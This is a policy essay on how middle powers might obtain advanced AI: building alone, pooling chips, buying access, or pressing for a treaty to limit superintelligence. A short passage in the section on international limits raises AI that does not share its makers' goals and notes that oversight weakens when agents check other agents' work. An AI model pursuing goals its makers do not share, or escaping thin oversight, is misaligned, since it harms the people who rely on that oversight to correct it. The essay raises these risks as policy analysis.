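The case for the full 10,000 chips is mostly that they insure against the risk that Chinese developers might stop publishing their best weights. A country with its own research team could then keep improving the last model it had downloaded. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks open models are an unreliable source of advanced AI for this reason, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to releases as the models become more dangerous. The value of the insurance depends on how likely releases are to stop, and a finance minister who has to give up $680 million in rent may well prefer to wait.

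The premise that governments would use their chips for AI research did not hold in December 2026 for a dedicated program of 10,000 chips or more. A smaller effort that uses idle chips within a national model project needs much less political will and could start at any time.

### Strategies for smaller powers

Whether a government should want automated research depends on how it plans to get advanced AI. Writers on the subject recommend four broad strategies.

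#### Building alone

A country that builds its own models doesn't have to negotiate with allies, and it can adapt the models to its own laws and languages. It could aim for the frontier or settle for being a "fast follower" that stays a few months behind.

Leicht rejects both reaching the frontier and following closely behind it. He estimates that reaching the frontier would cost $500 billion over four years, which no middle power could pay alone. He argues that as long as the United States sells access to its best models, a country would do better to buy it than to become a fast follower. If the United States stops selling access, a follower can no longer observe the models well enough to copy them, and second place won't protect the country anyway. He adds that a follower's coding agents will always be worse than the leader's, so the gap will grow.

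The dilemma leaves out the middle case, where American models are usually available but can disappear for a few weeks or become much more expensive. A follower would be valuable then, and Leicht himself suggests in *Import Imperatives* keeping one among close allies as a fallback. His point about coding agents has also weakened since he wrote *The Moonshot* in June 2026, because a follower can now use Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the laboratories' unreleased models are presumably better.

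#### Pooling chips with allies

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of countries could reach the AI frontier together. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it, so ten countries can share one training run and each get the full benefit. They point to Airbus and the European physics laboratory CERN as examples to follow. They project that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion.

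Those figures are lower than Leicht's $500 billion because they cover only one run and one cluster. Leicht's estimate covers four years of spending, including $275 billion to $300 billion for about 3 million chips and their data centers, $80 billion to keep the support of voters and host regions, and staff costs. His 3 million chips would equal roughly 7 million H100s, more than ten times what all seven European gigafactories would have at full size. The blueprint also assumed that gigafactories would deliver their chips by 2027, but none will open before the second half of 2028.

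The hardest problem is American pressure, because Washington could refuse to sell the chips or offer one member a better deal to leave. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He proposes requiring every member to commit most of its money in advance, and threatening to withhold things American chipmakers need, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. He admits that this is very risky, because it uses up bargaining power that could have helped the countries get access.

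A less ambitious pool would avoid most of these difficulties. JUPITER, India's public chips, and South Korea's allocated chips and 2026 purchase are together equivalent to about 116,000 H100s. If each program lent a quarter of its capacity, the pool would have the equivalent of 29,000 H100s, enough to match a small open-weight developer. The chips would be on two continents, but the partners could share results instead of splitting a single run. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* supports a similar arrangement, with countries pooling what needs scale and keeping control of their own applications. The US government would also have less reason to object, because the partners would not be trying to overtake OpenAI.

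#### Buying access

Leicht prefers a "compute for access" strategy, in which a middle power hosts data centers for American developers, and in return the developers guarantee its government and companies access to their best models. Chatham House describes a stronger form, in which a country commits fully to either the American or the Chinese system in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs.

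Forethought also advises middle powers to buy access, because catching up with the United States looks very hard. To get good terms, middle powers could invest in the leading AI companies and use those companies' models so widely that cutting off access would be expensive. They would also need a believable alternative, which in practice means being willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Forethought grants that this is far outside what most governments would now consider.

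The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models is the best argument against relying on access to foreign models. According to Leicht, the US government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and hardly considered its allies, who lost access anyway. A contract with a company gives little protection if the company's own government cuts off access.

Leicht still favors buying AI, because the alternatives cost much more, but he wants countries to match the remedy to the risk. Competition between suppliers protects against price increases. Data centers at home and suppliers in several countries protect against rationing. To prepare for a complete cutoff, a country needs its own secure data centers for essential work and a weaker model to fall back on. Buying makes sense for hospitals and tax offices but works less well for automated AI research. A frontier laboratory has little reason to help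 its competitors, so it could sell a country excellent AI for every use except building more AI. Leicht says Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models.

#### Pressing for international limits

The other three strategies could all increase the number of organizations running automated research, either directly or by spreading chips and expertise. Forethought warns that a larger number of powerful actors makes wars more likely, along with races to develop dangerous technology, including AI that doesn't share its makers' goals. National programs with fewer experienced researchers must rely more on agents to check other agents' work, so oversight would be weakest in the countries that gain most from automation.

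Forethought also gives reasons for having more actors. If the United States became globally dominant and its political system then failed, nobody would be left to correct it. Many middle powers are also sturdy democracies. Finally, a small program that trails the frontier is unlikely to create the most dangerous systems first, though this reason weakens if open models make research much cheaper.

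Governments worried about this could press for a treaty instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (first published November 2025) is a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing toward superintelligence. The two countries would check each other's compliance and be the first members of the governing council. Smaller powers would start without a vote, but the council could admit states with special leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, which supplies chipmaking machines, and South Korea, which supplies memory, would have a good claim to membership.

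One objection is that countries outside the agreement would carry on building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team proposed such an agreement, replies that it can work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter the holdouts.

That reply is convincing for frontier training, which takes more than a million chips that only a few companies can make. It is weaker for a fleet of 1,400 research agents, which needs only 14 racks and whose work is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. A treaty could still keep such a program small by cutting off its supply of new chips.
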